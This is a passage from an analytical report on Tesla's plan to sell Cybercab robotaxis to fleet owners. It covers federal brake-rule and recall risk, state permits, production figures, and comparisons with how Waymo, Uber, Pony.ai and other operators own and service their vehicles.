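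That is probably why Tesla never applied. Asking for an exemption from the brake rule would also amount to admitting that the car doesn't meet it.

Axios describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the rules will hold up, or that the government will change them before the disagreement matters. Tesla has decent reasons to make that bet. The Trump administration wants more driverless cars, and NHTSA is already rewriting the standards at issue. Moravy told investors in July that Tesla had "a great relationship" with the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison. But he said this before NHTSA opened the audit, and Morrison said in September that the agency had to make sure companies followed all of its laws.

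New rules might also come too late for the first buyers. One proposal came out in late June, and Gear Live reported in September that it wasn't final. A car generally has to meet the standards in force when it was built, so a Cybercab built in 2026 could still violate the foot-brake rule even if NHTSA later drops it for new cars. The agency could take enforcement action over those older cars, but it would have little reason to.

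The uncertainty will most likely continue for the next year. Zoox's case went on for years without a dramatic ruling, and NHTSA may prefer to finish its new rules rather than fight Tesla over the old ones. But an unresolved investigation is already a problem for a company borrowing $600,000 to buy twenty cars, because a lender will ask about it.

### What an adverse finding would mean for cars already sold

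If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab didn't comply, Tesla would have to stop selling it. Tesla couldn't get around the ban by keeping all the new cars for itself, because the law also forbids a company from introducing a noncompliant vehicle into interstate commerce.

Tesla would also have to recall the cars already on the road. Federal law requires a carmaker to notify owners and fix the problem for free, by repairing the car, replacing it, or refunding its price minus depreciation. Tesla has handled many recalls easily. For example, when some of its vehicles had parking lights brighter than the standard allows, it released a free software update and planned to mail letters to the owners (NHTSA, 2025).

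Tesla can't add a brake pedal with a software update, as it could dim a light. It might be able to fit a pedal, although a working one in a driverless taxi would let any passenger stamp on the brakes. It could also ask NHTSA to rule that the violation has no real effect on safety, which would excuse it from the recall. The argument would be fairly strong if the car's software braked as well as a person could. If NHTSA rejected it, Tesla might have to offer refunds. If a car lasts four years, as the middle case assumes, an owner would get back about $15,000 after running it for two.

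Federal law doesn't order owners to stop using a recalled car, but Tesla can stop a Cybercab from driving by switching off its software. State law could also stop the cars. Texas allows a vehicle to drive itself only if its driving system complies with federal safety standards, so a federal finding of noncompliance could quickly make it unlawful to run Cybercabs there.

The recall law covers the car but not lost fares. A fleet owner could try to recover those from Tesla in court or under its contract, but the terms reported so far include no such compensation. Ordinary business-interruption insurance probably wouldn't cover them either, since it usually pays only after physical damage. In the middle case, twenty stopped cars would cost the owner $38,000 a month, so a six-month fix would cost roughly $228,000, or 38% of what the owner paid for the cars.

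If Tesla kept the cars, it would bear all of that loss. Selling them before NHTSA decides passes some of the regulatory risk to the buyer. A careful buyer would want any buyback promise to cover a ruling against the car.

### State rules

The federal government regulates how cars must be built, and states decide who may operate them on their roads. The three states that matter most to Tesla take quite different approaches.

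Texas required very little of driverless-car companies until a 2025 law made them get authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles before carrying passengers or goods commercially with no human driver. Applicants must certify that their vehicles can follow traffic laws and stop safely if the driving system fails. The department can suspend the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

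The number of authorized Cybercabs on the state's records rose from 45 in early September to 1,107 by November 26, so paperwork evidently isn't holding Tesla back.

Florida doesn't require a special permit for driverless cars. Its law treats the driving system as the operator and requires at least $1 million of liability coverage when a driverless car carries passengers for a ride-hailing network. Like Texas, Florida expects the vehicles to meet federal standards.

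California has the strictest rules. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and then deploy driverless cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Tesla still has no driverless service there, so Jason Maxwell's three planned California depots depend on the state moving much faster than it has so far.

These rules are easy to apply when one company does everything, but harder when a fleet owner has the car, Tesla supplies the software and a third company sells the ride. The table lists the most likely holder of each permit when the roles are split this way. The entries are inferred from how the rules work, because nobody has yet tested the rules with a Cybercab.

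| Requirement | If the owner uses Tesla's app | If the owner uses another app, such as Uber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas driverless authorization | Tesla | Probably still Tesla |
| Texas ride-hailing permit | Tesla | Uber |
| Florida insurance | The fleet owner or Tesla | The fleet owner or Uber |
| California vehicle permits | Tesla, as maker of the driving system | Tesla |
| California passenger permit | Probably Tesla | Unclear |

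The Texas authorization is the one that matters now. In theory a fleet owner could apply for its own, but it would have to vouch for software it can't inspect or change. Under the state's traffic-law definition, Tesla also appears to be the operator. The simplest arrangement would be for Tesla to add the fleet owner's cars to its own authorization.

That would save the owner a lot of paperwork but make the owner's business depend on Tesla's conduct. If the state suspended Tesla's authorization after one of Tesla's own taxis hurt somebody, the fleet owner's cars would have to stop too, even if they had perfect records. Switching from Tesla's app to Uber wouldn't help, because Tesla's software would still be driving the cars.

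Texas requires authorization only for commercial use, so people who buy a Cybercab for personal use probably don't need authorization. This may be another small reason for Tesla to start with private buyers.

### How many cars Tesla has built

No official production total has appeared since Tesla began making the Cybercab in April. NHTSA estimated the number of cars at 1,000 in early September, but Hogan wrote in late October that Tesla had built a few hundred. NHTSA's figure may include cars that Tesla had certified but not finished.

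The Texas records give a firmer minimum of 1,107 Cybercabs built by November 26, not counting any that Tesla was testing elsewhere or hadn't registered. The number on record grew by about 13 a day from early September, and by 37 a day in the nine days to November 26. Tesla registers cars in large batches, so the faster rate may partly reflect cars built weeks earlier. If that rate does match production, Tesla was building about 13,500 Cybercabs a year, or 11% of the 125,000 it says the factory can make.

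A factory's capacity is what its machines could produce if everything went well, not a forecast. In its second-quarter letter to shareholders, Tesla called batteries "the main limiting factor to near-term vehicle production volume increase," Axios reported.

There were only about a thousand Cybercabs in November. A new production line that is still speeding up and Musk's caution about putting more taxis on the road before their software is ready explain this better than a battery shortage does. At 48 kilowatt-hours each, 1,107 Cybercabs need about 53 megawatt-hours of batteries, roughly as much as 700 Model Ys. Tesla sells hundreds of thousands of cars a quarter, so it could have found that many cells unless the Cybercab needs an especially scarce type.

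Batteries become a constraint at full capacity. Building 125,000 Cybercabs a year would take 6 gigawatt-hours of cells, and Tesla's other customers want batteries too. In October, EconoTimes reported that Tesla's backlog of passenger-vehicle orders was at a four-year high and that the company cited battery limits. If the Cybercab and Model Y can use the same cells, putting those cells in Cybercabs would delay Model Y deliveries.

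Tesla also plans to stop making the Cybertruck, its electric pickup, to free factory space for the Cybercab. That would free some batteries too. A Cybertruck's battery holds about 123 kilowatt-hours, enough for two and a half Cybercabs, though again only if the cells are interchangeable. The pickup has sold far below Tesla's original hopes, so ending it would free less battery capacity than the size of each battery suggests.

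### What scarce cars mean for fleet buyers

Tesla has plenty of uses for the cars it builds. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) reported from the shareholder meeting that Tesla planned to take the Cybercab to Las Vegas and Arizona after Austin, Dallas and Miami. In each new city, Tesla needs enough cars to keep waiting times short before it can earn much there.

The next table gives estimates of how many cars would be left for outside buyers, again assuming that Tesla keeps 90% of them and private individuals buy none.

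| Cybercabs built in a year | Left for outside buyers | Fleets of twenty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500, the limit under an exemption | 250 | 12 |
| 13,500, the late-November pace | 1,350 | 67 |
| 125,000, stated capacity | 12,500 | 625 |

Tesla could sell a larger share of its Cybercabs, starting with the several hundred that seemed to be idle in late November. But those cars are of little use to anyone else until Tesla opens more service areas.

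Small fleets therefore have a better chance than large ones of getting cars in 2027. Tesla could supply a few local companies with twenty cars each and learn from them without slowing its own expansion. A thousand cars would take about 27 days of output at the late-November pace, so a transport company that wanted that many would probably have to accept them in small batches while paying rent on a depot big enough for all of them.

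## How Waymo and other operators get their vehicles

No large American robotaxi company sells its vehicles to small fleet owners, as Tesla would under this plan. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the market, buys cars from carmakers, adds its own driving system and keeps the cars. Zoox builds and keeps its own vehicles. Uber has agreed to deploy cars that run on another company's software. In China, some driving-software companies let taxi firms pay for the cars, which is closer to what Tesla's September form suggested.

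### Waymo's three carmakers

Most of Waymo's cars are still Jaguar I-Paces, an electric SUV that Waymo can no longer get. In May 2025 it had 1,500 of them and had just received its last shipment, according to CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026*. It planned to add 2,000 more cars by 2026, so it can have at most about 3,500 Jaguars.

Waymo's next model is the Ojai, a boxy electric van from Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely. Waymo opened it to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026) reported that about 300 were in commercial service and that the vans would reach Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego later in the year.

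Hyundai is the third supplier. On July 8, Waymo (2026) said its Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars had begun driving themselves with a specialist on board, so they weren't yet ready for passengers. Hyundai has since said it plans to build "tens of thousands" of them for Waymo (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

None of these carmakers supplies the driving system. Waymo fits the Jaguars with sensors, computers and software at a factory in Mesa, Arizona. It set up the factory with Magna, a large auto-parts company that also assembles cars for other brands. The transportation reporter Andrew Hawkins described the factory when Waymo first gave details of its fleet.

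Buying cars this way gives Waymo some independence from carmakers. If Zeekr raised its prices, or if the US government made Chinese vehicles harder to import, Waymo could order more from Hyundai, though it would need time to adapt and test its system on each new model. Carmakers also can't stop a Waymo from driving by ending a software subscription, as Tesla could with a Cybercab.

### How fast the fleet is supposed to grow

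Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026. It aims to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026), a Reuters summary of Semafor's report. Semafor got those targets from people familiar with the plan, not from a Waymo announcement.

Waymo's year-end target of 8,000 cars looks very ambitious. It added about 2,500 cars between May 2025 and October 2026, or roughly five a day. To go from 4,000 to 8,000 between October 19 and December 31, it would have to add 55 a day. Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as still putting the fleet at roughly 4,000 in early November. Waymo will probably miss the target unless thousands of nearly finished cars were waiting in Arizona.

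If Waymo reaches 8,000 cars first, its 2027 target requires a slower pace of about 33 cars a day. Tesla was adding about 37 Cybercabs a day to the Texas records in late November, so a carmaker can reach that pace. Waymo, however, has to get its cars from other companies and then convert them. Almost all its growth has to come from the Ojai and the Ioniq 5, and in the summer one had only 300 cars in service and the other had none.

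### What the cars cost and who pays

Waymo doesn't publish the cost of a finished car. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, said in 2021 that a Jaguar with all its sensors and computers cost no more than a moderately equipped Mercedes S-Class. That meant well over $100,000 in the United States. The figure is old, and Waymo designed its newer driving system to be cheaper. It has 13 cameras, for example, compared with 29 in the Jaguars' system.

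Even at an assumed $100,000 each, the 16,000 cars Waymo wants to add would cost $1.6 billion. The same number of Cybercabs would cost about $480 million at Tesla's list price. This is a large advantage for Tesla if its camera-only cars can do the same work.

Waymo is paying for the expansion with money from its own investors and lenders. In February, Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion from investors, partly to expand its fleet. In October, it borrowed $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street, Collins reported. It plans to spend some of the loan on the new cars, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026), the Semafor article on which the other reports are based.

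Divided among all 16,000 cars, the loan would come to $312,500 per car, which is surely far more than each one costs. Waymo also needs money for depots and new cities.

The loan may be expensive, though. Reuters reported before the deal closed that the debt would be unrated and could carry an interest rate more than five percentage points above the benchmark. Five points on $5 billion is $250 million a year, or $12,500 for each of 20,000 cars. Even without the benchmark rate itself, that is more than the $7,498 a Cybercab loses in value each year in the middle case for a fleet owner.

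Waymo uses outside money while keeping ownership of its taxis. Its lenders earn interest, and Waymo keeps the customers and any profit. It also bears any losses, because it owes the interest even if the cars stand idle. A fleet operator that bought Cybercabs would bear such losses itself, and would probably want a higher return than a lender does.

Tesla can borrow too, so Waymo's loan weakens the argument that a robotaxi company needs fleet owners to pay for its cars, at least while lenders are this willing to make such loans.

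### The companies that service Waymo's cars

Waymo contracts out much of its depot work. In September 2025 it was planning to open in Miami with Moove, an electric-vehicle fleet company, and in Dallas with Avis Budget, a car rental company (Fortune, 2025). *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* (Tamburin and Muller, 2026) reports that Waymo was still working with both companies a year later, and names a third servicing company, Avomo.

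Moove first looked after Waymo's cars in Phoenix and later took on those in Miami. Avomo looks after the cars that Waymo offers through Uber in Austin and Atlanta. The companies haven't published what Waymo pays for servicing, so it's impossible to compare their fees with the $20 a day in the middle case.

Avis already had parking lots, mechanics and cleaners. A rental company washes and inspects each car when a customer returns it, which is close to what a robotaxi needs every night. Avis can do this work for Waymo without buying expensive cars or predicting how many people in Dallas will want rides. Hertz lost money on its Teslas, so servicing another company's robotaxis is probably a safer way for a rental company to enter the business than buying its own.

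### Flexdrive in Nashville

The best-documented of these arrangements is in Nashville, where Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive services the cars. Axios reported that Lyft bought Flexdrive in 2020 to help supply its drivers with rental cars. By April 2026, Flexdrive managed roughly 15,000 vehicles from 24 sites across North America, according to its chief executive, Parks (2026), in *Flexdrive by Lyft’s Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville*.

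The work is divided like this:

1. Waymo supplies the cars and the software that drives them. Lyft (2025) calls them "Waymo's AVs" (autonomous vehicles) in its announcement, so Waymo almost certainly owns them.
2. Lyft builds the depot, and Flexdrive runs it.
3. Flexdrive charges, cleans and maintains the cars, whichever app sends them out.
4. A passenger can book through Waymo's app or Lyft's. On Lyft, the app may match a rider with a Waymo automatically, but the rider can decline and wait for a human driver.

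Waymo first opened the service to riders on its own app. Waymo (2026) announced the service in April and said that Lyft would start offering the rides later in the year. Lyft began on September 9.

Offering the cars through both apps should reduce idle time, because Lyft may have a rider when Waymo doesn't. Lyft also benefits from rides booked through Waymo, since Flexdrive services the cars either way, so it has less reason to compete with Waymo over which app passengers use. Neither company has said how they split the fare on Lyft bookings, so it is unclear how much those extra riders are worth to Waymo.

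The main depot covers 80,000 square feet near the airport. According to Byrom's *Hundreds Of Waymo Vehicles To Be Added In Nashville Fleet* (2026), it was due to open on October 12, about 13 months after Lyft announced the partnership. Flexdrive also plans smaller sites around the city where cars can charge and get a quick clean without returning to the depot. In November, Lyft was planning to enlarge the Nashville fleet again and extend the service toward the airport, according to Tessier's *Lyft accélère le déploiement des robotaxis Waymo* (2026).

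Parks wrote that Flexdrive was creating more than 70 full-time jobs in Nashville in 2026, including technicians, managers and maintenance specialists. This allows a rough check on servicing costs. If each job costs Flexdrive $50,000 a year, a fairly low assumption for skilled staff, 70 jobs would cost $3.5 million a year. That would be about $19 a day per car for a fleet of 500, or about $32 for a fleet of 300.

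Judging by the Nashville numbers, which leave out rent, equipment and cleaning supplies, the middle case's $20 a day is probably too low for a new depot. A Cybercab has fewer sensors to maintain, and Flexdrive may have hired people for cars that haven't arrived yet, so the cost per car could fall. But a fleet owner with only twenty Cybercabs couldn't spread its managers' pay over hundreds of cars. At $30 a day, the middle-case profit falls by more than half.

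In Nashville, Lyft is supplying Waymo with a building, chargers and a trained local workforce, without buying any cars from Waymo. Tesla could make the same arrangement with the companies that selected "mobility hubs" on its form. A depot company would want a long contract with guaranteed payments before it built anything, but it would take less risk than a company that had to pay for both the depot and the cars.

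### Why the Uber partnership is ending

In Austin and Atlanta, passengers can get a Waymo only through Uber's app, and Uber is responsible for cleaning and charging the cars. Waymo and Uber signed their agreement in 2023 and began with a pilot in Phoenix, where Waymo also had its own app. They ended the pilot in the spring of 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*).

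Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Popa reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026) that an Uber spokesperson confirmed the notice and said it would free Uber to bring in other robotaxi companies there. Uber's shares fell more than 4% that day. The contract probably runs until May 2028, according to Huang's *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies* (2026). Uber plans to keep listing Waymo's cars until the contract ends, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

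Waymo was unhappy with how clean its cars were and how Uber routed them, according to 金融界's *Waymo拟终止与优步Robotaxi合作，2028年将独立进军奥斯汀亚特兰大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Financial Times and others. Uber complained that the cars suddenly became unavailable in bad weather and that the deal's financial terms were unsustainable. It also wrote to Waymo about cars illegally passing school buses.

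Uber and Waymo had begun lobbying against each other. In New Jersey, Uber proposed a three-year robotaxi pilot in which human drivers would provide at least 85% of rides, 金融界 reported. Waymo supported high license fees for new robotaxi operators, which an established company could pay more easily.

The deeper disagreement is over who has the relationship with the rider. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it was important for Waymo to have it. She told Bloomberg that booking through Uber had been "a little bit of a crapshoot" because riders didn't know whether they would get a Waymo. Waymo needed Uber's customers in its early days, but many visitors to Austin now already have the Waymo app.

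Lyft's arrangement avoids most of this because Waymo can reach passengers directly from the start. The two companies have less to fight over, though that could change if Lyft came to depend heavily on Waymo's cars. Problems have also had only a few months to emerge in Nashville, compared with three years in the partnership with Uber.

Waymo can leave Uber because it owns the cars and has its own app. Uber loses some rides, but it isn't left with thousands of vehicles it can't use, and it has about 18 months to find replacements. A Cybercab buyer whose partnership with Tesla ended would still own cars it couldn't use, so it would need at least as much notice as Uber got, as well as a buyback agreement.

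### Zoox builds everything itself

Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, has the business model closest to Tesla's present one. It designs the vehicle and the driving system, owns the cars, services them and sells rides through its own app. The vehicle seats four passengers facing each other, so it can carry families too large for a Cybercab.

In June 2025, Zoox opened a factory in Hayward, California, and said it could eventually build more than 10,000 vehicles a year there. It started offering rides in Las Vegas that September, and they were free until it got its federal exemption.

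Zoox hasn't needed to sell vehicles to raise money, since Amazon can easily pay for a small fleet. The cap in its exemption would also leave it few vehicles to spare. Its example shows that one company can do all five jobs in a few cities, but it isn't much help in judging whether one could do them in fifty.

### Uber's cars with Nuro's software

Uber is responding to the loss of Waymo by getting cars that it controls. In July 2025 it announced a deal with Lucid, an American electric carmaker, and Nuro, which makes driving software. Uber said it aimed to put at least 20,000 Lucid Gravity SUVs on its app over six years, starting in a major American city in late 2026. It also agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid.

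Lucid builds the car and fits the sensors and computers on its own assembly line in Arizona. Nuro supplies the software. Uber or its fleet partners will own and operate the cars, and riders will be able to book them only through Uber's app.

This looks a lot like a fleet sale in which the buyer depends on another company's software. The buyer's risk is substantial because, at the Gravity's starting retail price of about $80,000, 20,000 of them would cost about $1.6 billion before adding any sensors.

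But Uber is a much stronger buyer than a company with twenty Cybercabs. It has millions of passengers and decides which car to send them. It also has a stake in Lucid and can threaten to give its next order to another supplier. Nuro can't put large numbers of its own cars on Uber's app, as Tesla could on the Robotaxi app. Uber has also been investing heavily in depots and chargers for driverless cars, Tamburin and Muller reported, so it won't have to find a company like Flexdrive in every city.

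Uber's fleet partners are in a position closer to a Cybercab owner's. A partner that buys fifty Gravitys will depend on Nuro's software to drive them and on Uber to supply passengers, but those two companies at least have different interests. Nuro wants the cars that use its software to be busy on any terms, while Uber also has to keep its human drivers and other robotaxi suppliers happy. A Cybercab owner would depend on Tesla for both software and passengers, and Tesla would also own most of the competing cars.

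Lyft has a similar, smaller plan that would let it sell rides without having to buy the cars. In February 2025 it said that Marubeni, a Japanese trading company, would own and finance cars with driving technology from Mobileye, an Israeli company, and offer them on Lyft in Dallas as soon as 2026. Marubeni already finances and manages large vehicle fleets.

### Chinese companies that let others pay for the cars

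China's robotaxi companies have gone further in this direction. Pony.ai, which makes driving software and runs its own robotaxis, calls its version an "asset-light" model. Carmakers such as Toyota, GAC and BAIC build the cars with Pony.ai's system installed. A partner can pay for the cars, while Pony.ai earns money from the technology and its upkeep.

In 2025, Pony.ai named two partners of this kind, the large Shenzhen taxi company Xihu Group and the ride-hailing company Sunlight Mobility. It planned to deploy more than 1,000 cars with Xihu over several years. In November 2025, Pony.ai told investors that it had 961 robotaxis and expected more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. It owned most of the 961, so the partners' role was to help it grow, much as Axios imagined fleet owners helping Tesla.

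WeRide, a competitor based in Guangzhou, had nearly 750 robotaxis in late 2025. It earns revenue from selling vehicles and from services. In Abu Dhabi, passengers book its cars through Uber's app, and a local company runs the fleet. Its main robotaxi there comes from Geely, which also makes Waymo's Ojai. WeRide said in October 2025 that removing the safety officers would let the Abu Dhabi fleet break even on each car.

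Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs Apollo Go, which provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025. Baidu can build its newest robotaxi, the RT6, with or without a steering wheel. Baidu put the vehicle's cost at about $28,000 when it introduced the production version in 2024, so the Cybercab's $29,990 price isn't unusually low by Chinese standards.

Baidu told investors in 2025 that it was looking for partners such as taxi companies and fleet operators so that it wouldn't have to own every car. That July, it agreed with Uber to put thousands of Apollo Go cars on Uber's app outside the United States and mainland China. The companies didn't say in the announcement who would own the cars.

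### Who does what

The table breaks down these arrangements by the five jobs in a robotaxi business. The last row shows what a Tesla fleet sale would look like if Axios' guess is right.

| Operator | Builds the car | Supplies and fits the driving system | Owns the car | Services it | Sells the ride |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, most cities | Jaguar, Zeekr; Hyundai in testing | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo or contractors such as Moove and Avis | Waymo |
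| Waymo, Nashville | Same | Waymo | Waymo | Lyft's Flexdrive | Waymo and Lyft |
| Waymo, Austin and Atlanta | Same | Waymo | Waymo | Avomo, for Uber | Only Uber until January 2028 |
| Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox | Zoox |
| Uber, with Lucid and Nuro | Lucid | Nuro; Lucid fits the hardware | Uber or its fleet partners | Uber or its fleet partners | Uber |
| Pony.ai | Toyota, GAC, BAIC | Pony.ai, with the carmakers | Pony.ai or partners | Pony.ai or partners | Pony.ai and partners |
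| WeRide, Abu Dhabi | Geely | WeRide | WeRide or partners | A local fleet company | Uber and local services |
| Baidu | Jiangling Motors | Baidu | Mostly Baidu | Baidu or partners | Baidu, and Uber abroad |
| Tesla today | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla |
| Tesla, after a fleet sale | Tesla | Tesla | The fleet owner | The fleet owner | Tesla |

In every American service that has grown to a few hundred driverless cars, the company that supplies the software also owns the cars. This could be because the business is young. A buyer can't easily value a robotaxi until somebody has run one for years, and the company that wrote the software knows best what the car can do. As the technology gets more predictable, banks and leasing companies may become more willing to own the cars.

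Waymo pays other companies for their work, whereas a fleet owner would pay Tesla for the chance to earn fares. If fares fell by a third, Flexdrive could still make good money in Nashville, depending on its contract, but a Cybercab owner in the middle case would go from a profit to a loss.

### The closest match to a Tesla fleet sale

Among these operators, Pony.ai's partnerships with taxi companies are the closest match to Tesla's plan. The partner pays for cars that only work with Pony.ai's software, and Pony.ai runs its own robotaxis, which could compete with the partner's. Unlike Tesla, Pony.ai doesn't build the cars, but that matters little to the partner, who depends on Pony.ai to run them either way.

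The best results Pony.ai published in 2025 came from Guangzhou. In November, it told investors that revenue from its newest robotaxis there was covering their costs, including depreciation. Each averaged 23 rides and 299 yuan (about $42) of net revenue a day, or less than $2 a ride.

That supports the idea that a cheap robotaxi can pay for itself. But $42 a day wouldn't cover a Cybercab's costs in Texas, which come to about $69 a day in the middle case, before Tesla takes a platform fee. Pony.ai benefits from cheap Chinese labor and from dense cities where the next passenger is usually nearby. Its 23 rides a day are more impressive than its revenue. A Cybercab that completed that many at its $7.77 launch fare would take in $179 a day.

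The Guangzhou figure is also an average for the service, so it doesn't show what a partner earns after paying Pony.ai. If the technology fees were high enough, a taxi company could lose money on cars that look profitable in Pony.ai's accounts. The figure excludes research and head-office costs, and Pony.ai as a whole was still losing money.

Xihu would also start from a better position than the entrepreneurs who want ten or twenty Cybercabs. It already runs taxis in Shenzhen, so it has depots, staff and some idea of when and where passengers want rides, and it would still have its taxi business if the robotaxis disappointed.

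## Which companies might buy

There was no known order for a fleet of Cybercabs as of early December 2026. Many people had shown interest, which costs nothing.

BASENOR's *73,000 Sign Up for Cybercab Fleet* (2026) reported the largest figure for interest, saying that more than 73,000 people had clicked on Tesla's September form by September 5. BASENOR, which sells Tesla accessories, took the figure from a post on X by Sawyer Merritt, who posts news about Tesla. Despite the headline, these were clicks, not sign-ups, and many probably came from curious Tesla fans. The form fields that EVwire and Teslarati describe don't include how many cars an applicant wants or how it would pay for them.

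Still, Tesla would need very few of those people to be serious. If it keeps 90% of its Cybercabs and continues building them at the late-November pace, outside buyers will get about 1,350 a year. If one click in a thousand led to an order for twenty cars, orders would total 1,460 cars. Tesla is therefore unlikely to have trouble finding buyers in 2027, unless the contract deters them.

The only well-known buyer is the technology YouTuber Marques Brownlee. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*, reported that he had preordered one Cybercab, which he may use only privately. In 2024 Brownlee vowed to shave his head if Tesla sold one to a customer for $30,000 or less before 2027. Musk brought up the bet at the December shareholder meeting and said he hates losing bets. The few sales planned for December are therefore poor evidence of demand, especially from fleets.

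### Tesla's app or the buyer's own

A buyer's needs depend mostly on whose app would supply the passengers. A buyer using Tesla's app would need money for the cars and somewhere to park, charge and clean them. A company with its own app would want to send Cybercabs to its own customers, so Tesla would have to let the cars take bookings from a rival's app. That would require permission in the contract and a technical link between the two companies' systems.

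It would also require a new way to pay Tesla. In the middle case, Tesla earns about $8,000 a year per car from the assumed 20% platform fee. If the same rides came through Uber, Tesla would lose that fee and have to raise the subscription from $299 to about $970 a month to replace it. If Uber also kept 20% of fares, the two companies would take the equivalent of 40%. The owner breaks even at 37%, and so would lose about $1,200 a year on each car unless Uber kept the cars busier.

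Uber could avoid paying two fees by owning the cars itself. A company with its own app could therefore make more from a Cybercab than an independent owner using that app, which also makes such a company the riskiest buyer for Tesla.

| Buyer | What it already has | What it lacks | App it would want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber or Lyft | Passengers and an app | Enough driverless cars | Its own |
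| Taxi or shuttle operator | Depots, dispatchers, regular customers | Driving software | Its own, at least for regular customers |
| Rental or leasing company | Parking lots, mechanics, lenders | Taxi passengers | Any that keeps the cars busy |
| Investor | Money, in theory | Depots and staff | Tesla's |
| Local entrepreneur | Time and local knowledge | A depot and bargaining power | Tesla's |

### Uber and Lyft

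Uber would gain a cheap car, since a Cybercab's list price is less than half that of the Lucid Gravity SUVs Uber has agreed to deploy. The Cybercab has only two seats, but Uber has other cars to send to larger groups.

The obstacle to selling Cybercabs to Uber is that both companies want to control the passenger's side of the business. According to Singh's *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wants developers to compete over the car while Uber handles the passenger, booking, dispatch and payment. Musk wants Tesla to handle all of this itself because he expects no shortage of passengers.

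Musk could change his mind if that forecast turns out wrong. Uber now has more than 30 autonomous-vehicle partners. Singh reported that Zoox recently put its vehicles on Uber for the first time, even though it has its own app. If hundreds of Cybercabs stood idle, Tesla would have good reason to accept Uber's passengers too, but it could do that with its own cars, without selling any to Uber.

For now, investors see Uber and Tesla as rivals. Uber's shares fell 4% on September 8 because of the Cybercab, even though Uber's results gave shareholders no reason to sell, according to *Uber Falls 4% on Tesla Cybercab Threat as Slovenia Clears Full Self-Driving* (Moadel, 2026). A one-day price move is weak evidence about the businesses, and Uber's experience with Waymo is a better reason to doubt that it would buy many Cybercabs. Waymo has ended its Phoenix pilot with Uber and plans to offer its own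 app in Austin and Atlanta. Uber would take a bigger risk by owning thousands of cars that need a competitor's software.

Lyft is more likely to service Cybercabs at a depot than to buy them. It already services Waymo's cars in Nashville without owning them, and Jeremy Bird, Lyft's executive vice president of global growth, told Axios that the company wants to prove that arrangement "and then take it to scale." Lyft could do the same for Tesla even if Tesla never let Lyft's passengers book a Cybercab. Neither Uber nor Lyft is known to have ordered Cybercabs.

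### Taxi and shuttle operators

Engadget reported in October that Tesla planned to sell Cybercabs to "other transport companies." Taxi firms were the obvious candidates because they have depots, mechanics and dispatchers, and a Cybercab would let them offer rides without finding a driver for every shift.

Taxi companies that buy Cybercabs would also take on a risk that their drivers often bear today. Many American taxi companies rent cabs to drivers for a fixed fee, so the driver earns less on a slow night. With a Cybercab, the company would collect the fares and bear that loss itself.

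A taxi company that put twenty Cybercabs on Tesla's app would gain new passengers, but the fares would be low enough to take customers from its own human-driven cabs. It would do better to use the cars for people who already phone it for a ride, which requires the same permission from Tesla that Uber needs. It might have a better chance than Uber of getting that permission because its bookings are a much smaller threat to Tesla.

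The Cybercab seats two people, so a hotel whose airport shuttle carries twelve guests would need six of the cars, costing about $180,000, to move them all at once. The car would suit places where people travel one or two at a time throughout the day, such as a hospital campus or a retirement community, provided Tesla included the site in a service area.

No American taxi or shuttle company is known to have committed to buying Cybercabs, or to have refused.

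### What two seats rule out

Hetzner (2025) warned in *Tesla design chief drops bombshell leak* that demand for two-seat cars is tiny compared with demand for five-seaters. Most two-seaters are sports cars or minicars, and Musk was hoping to sell at least two million Cybercabs a year. The low demand is a serious problem for sales to private owners, who need one car that suits every kind of trip. It matters much less for taxis, because passengers can choose a different car for each ride.

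The best available figure still comes from Lars Moravy, who said that more than 90% of car miles involve two passengers or fewer. The share for taxi rides could be higher or lower, because commuters and business travelers usually ride alone, while friends going out for the evening often share a taxi.

If 10% of taxi rides need more than two seats, a fleet owner on Tesla's app would lose little as long as there were enough other passengers, because Tesla could send a Model Y to the larger groups. A company that owned only Cybercabs and used its own app would lose those rides. If no other rides replaced them, its middle-case profit would fall by about $3,200 per car per year.

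If one trip in ten needs a bigger car, a taxi company that runs only Cybercabs could lose more than one customer in ten. Someone who takes ten trips, each with a 10% chance of needing a bigger car, has about a 65% chance of needing one at least once. That person will then open another company's app and may keep using it. This calculation treats all customers alike, whereas a parent of three might need the extra seats every time, but a taxi company would probably still want some larger cars alongside its Cybercabs.

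At September's launch fare, a group splitting between two Cybercabs would pay $15.54 for a trip that cost $12.10 in one Model Y. Four adults might accept that on a busy night, but a parent alone with two small children can't split the group, because one child would have to ride without an adult.

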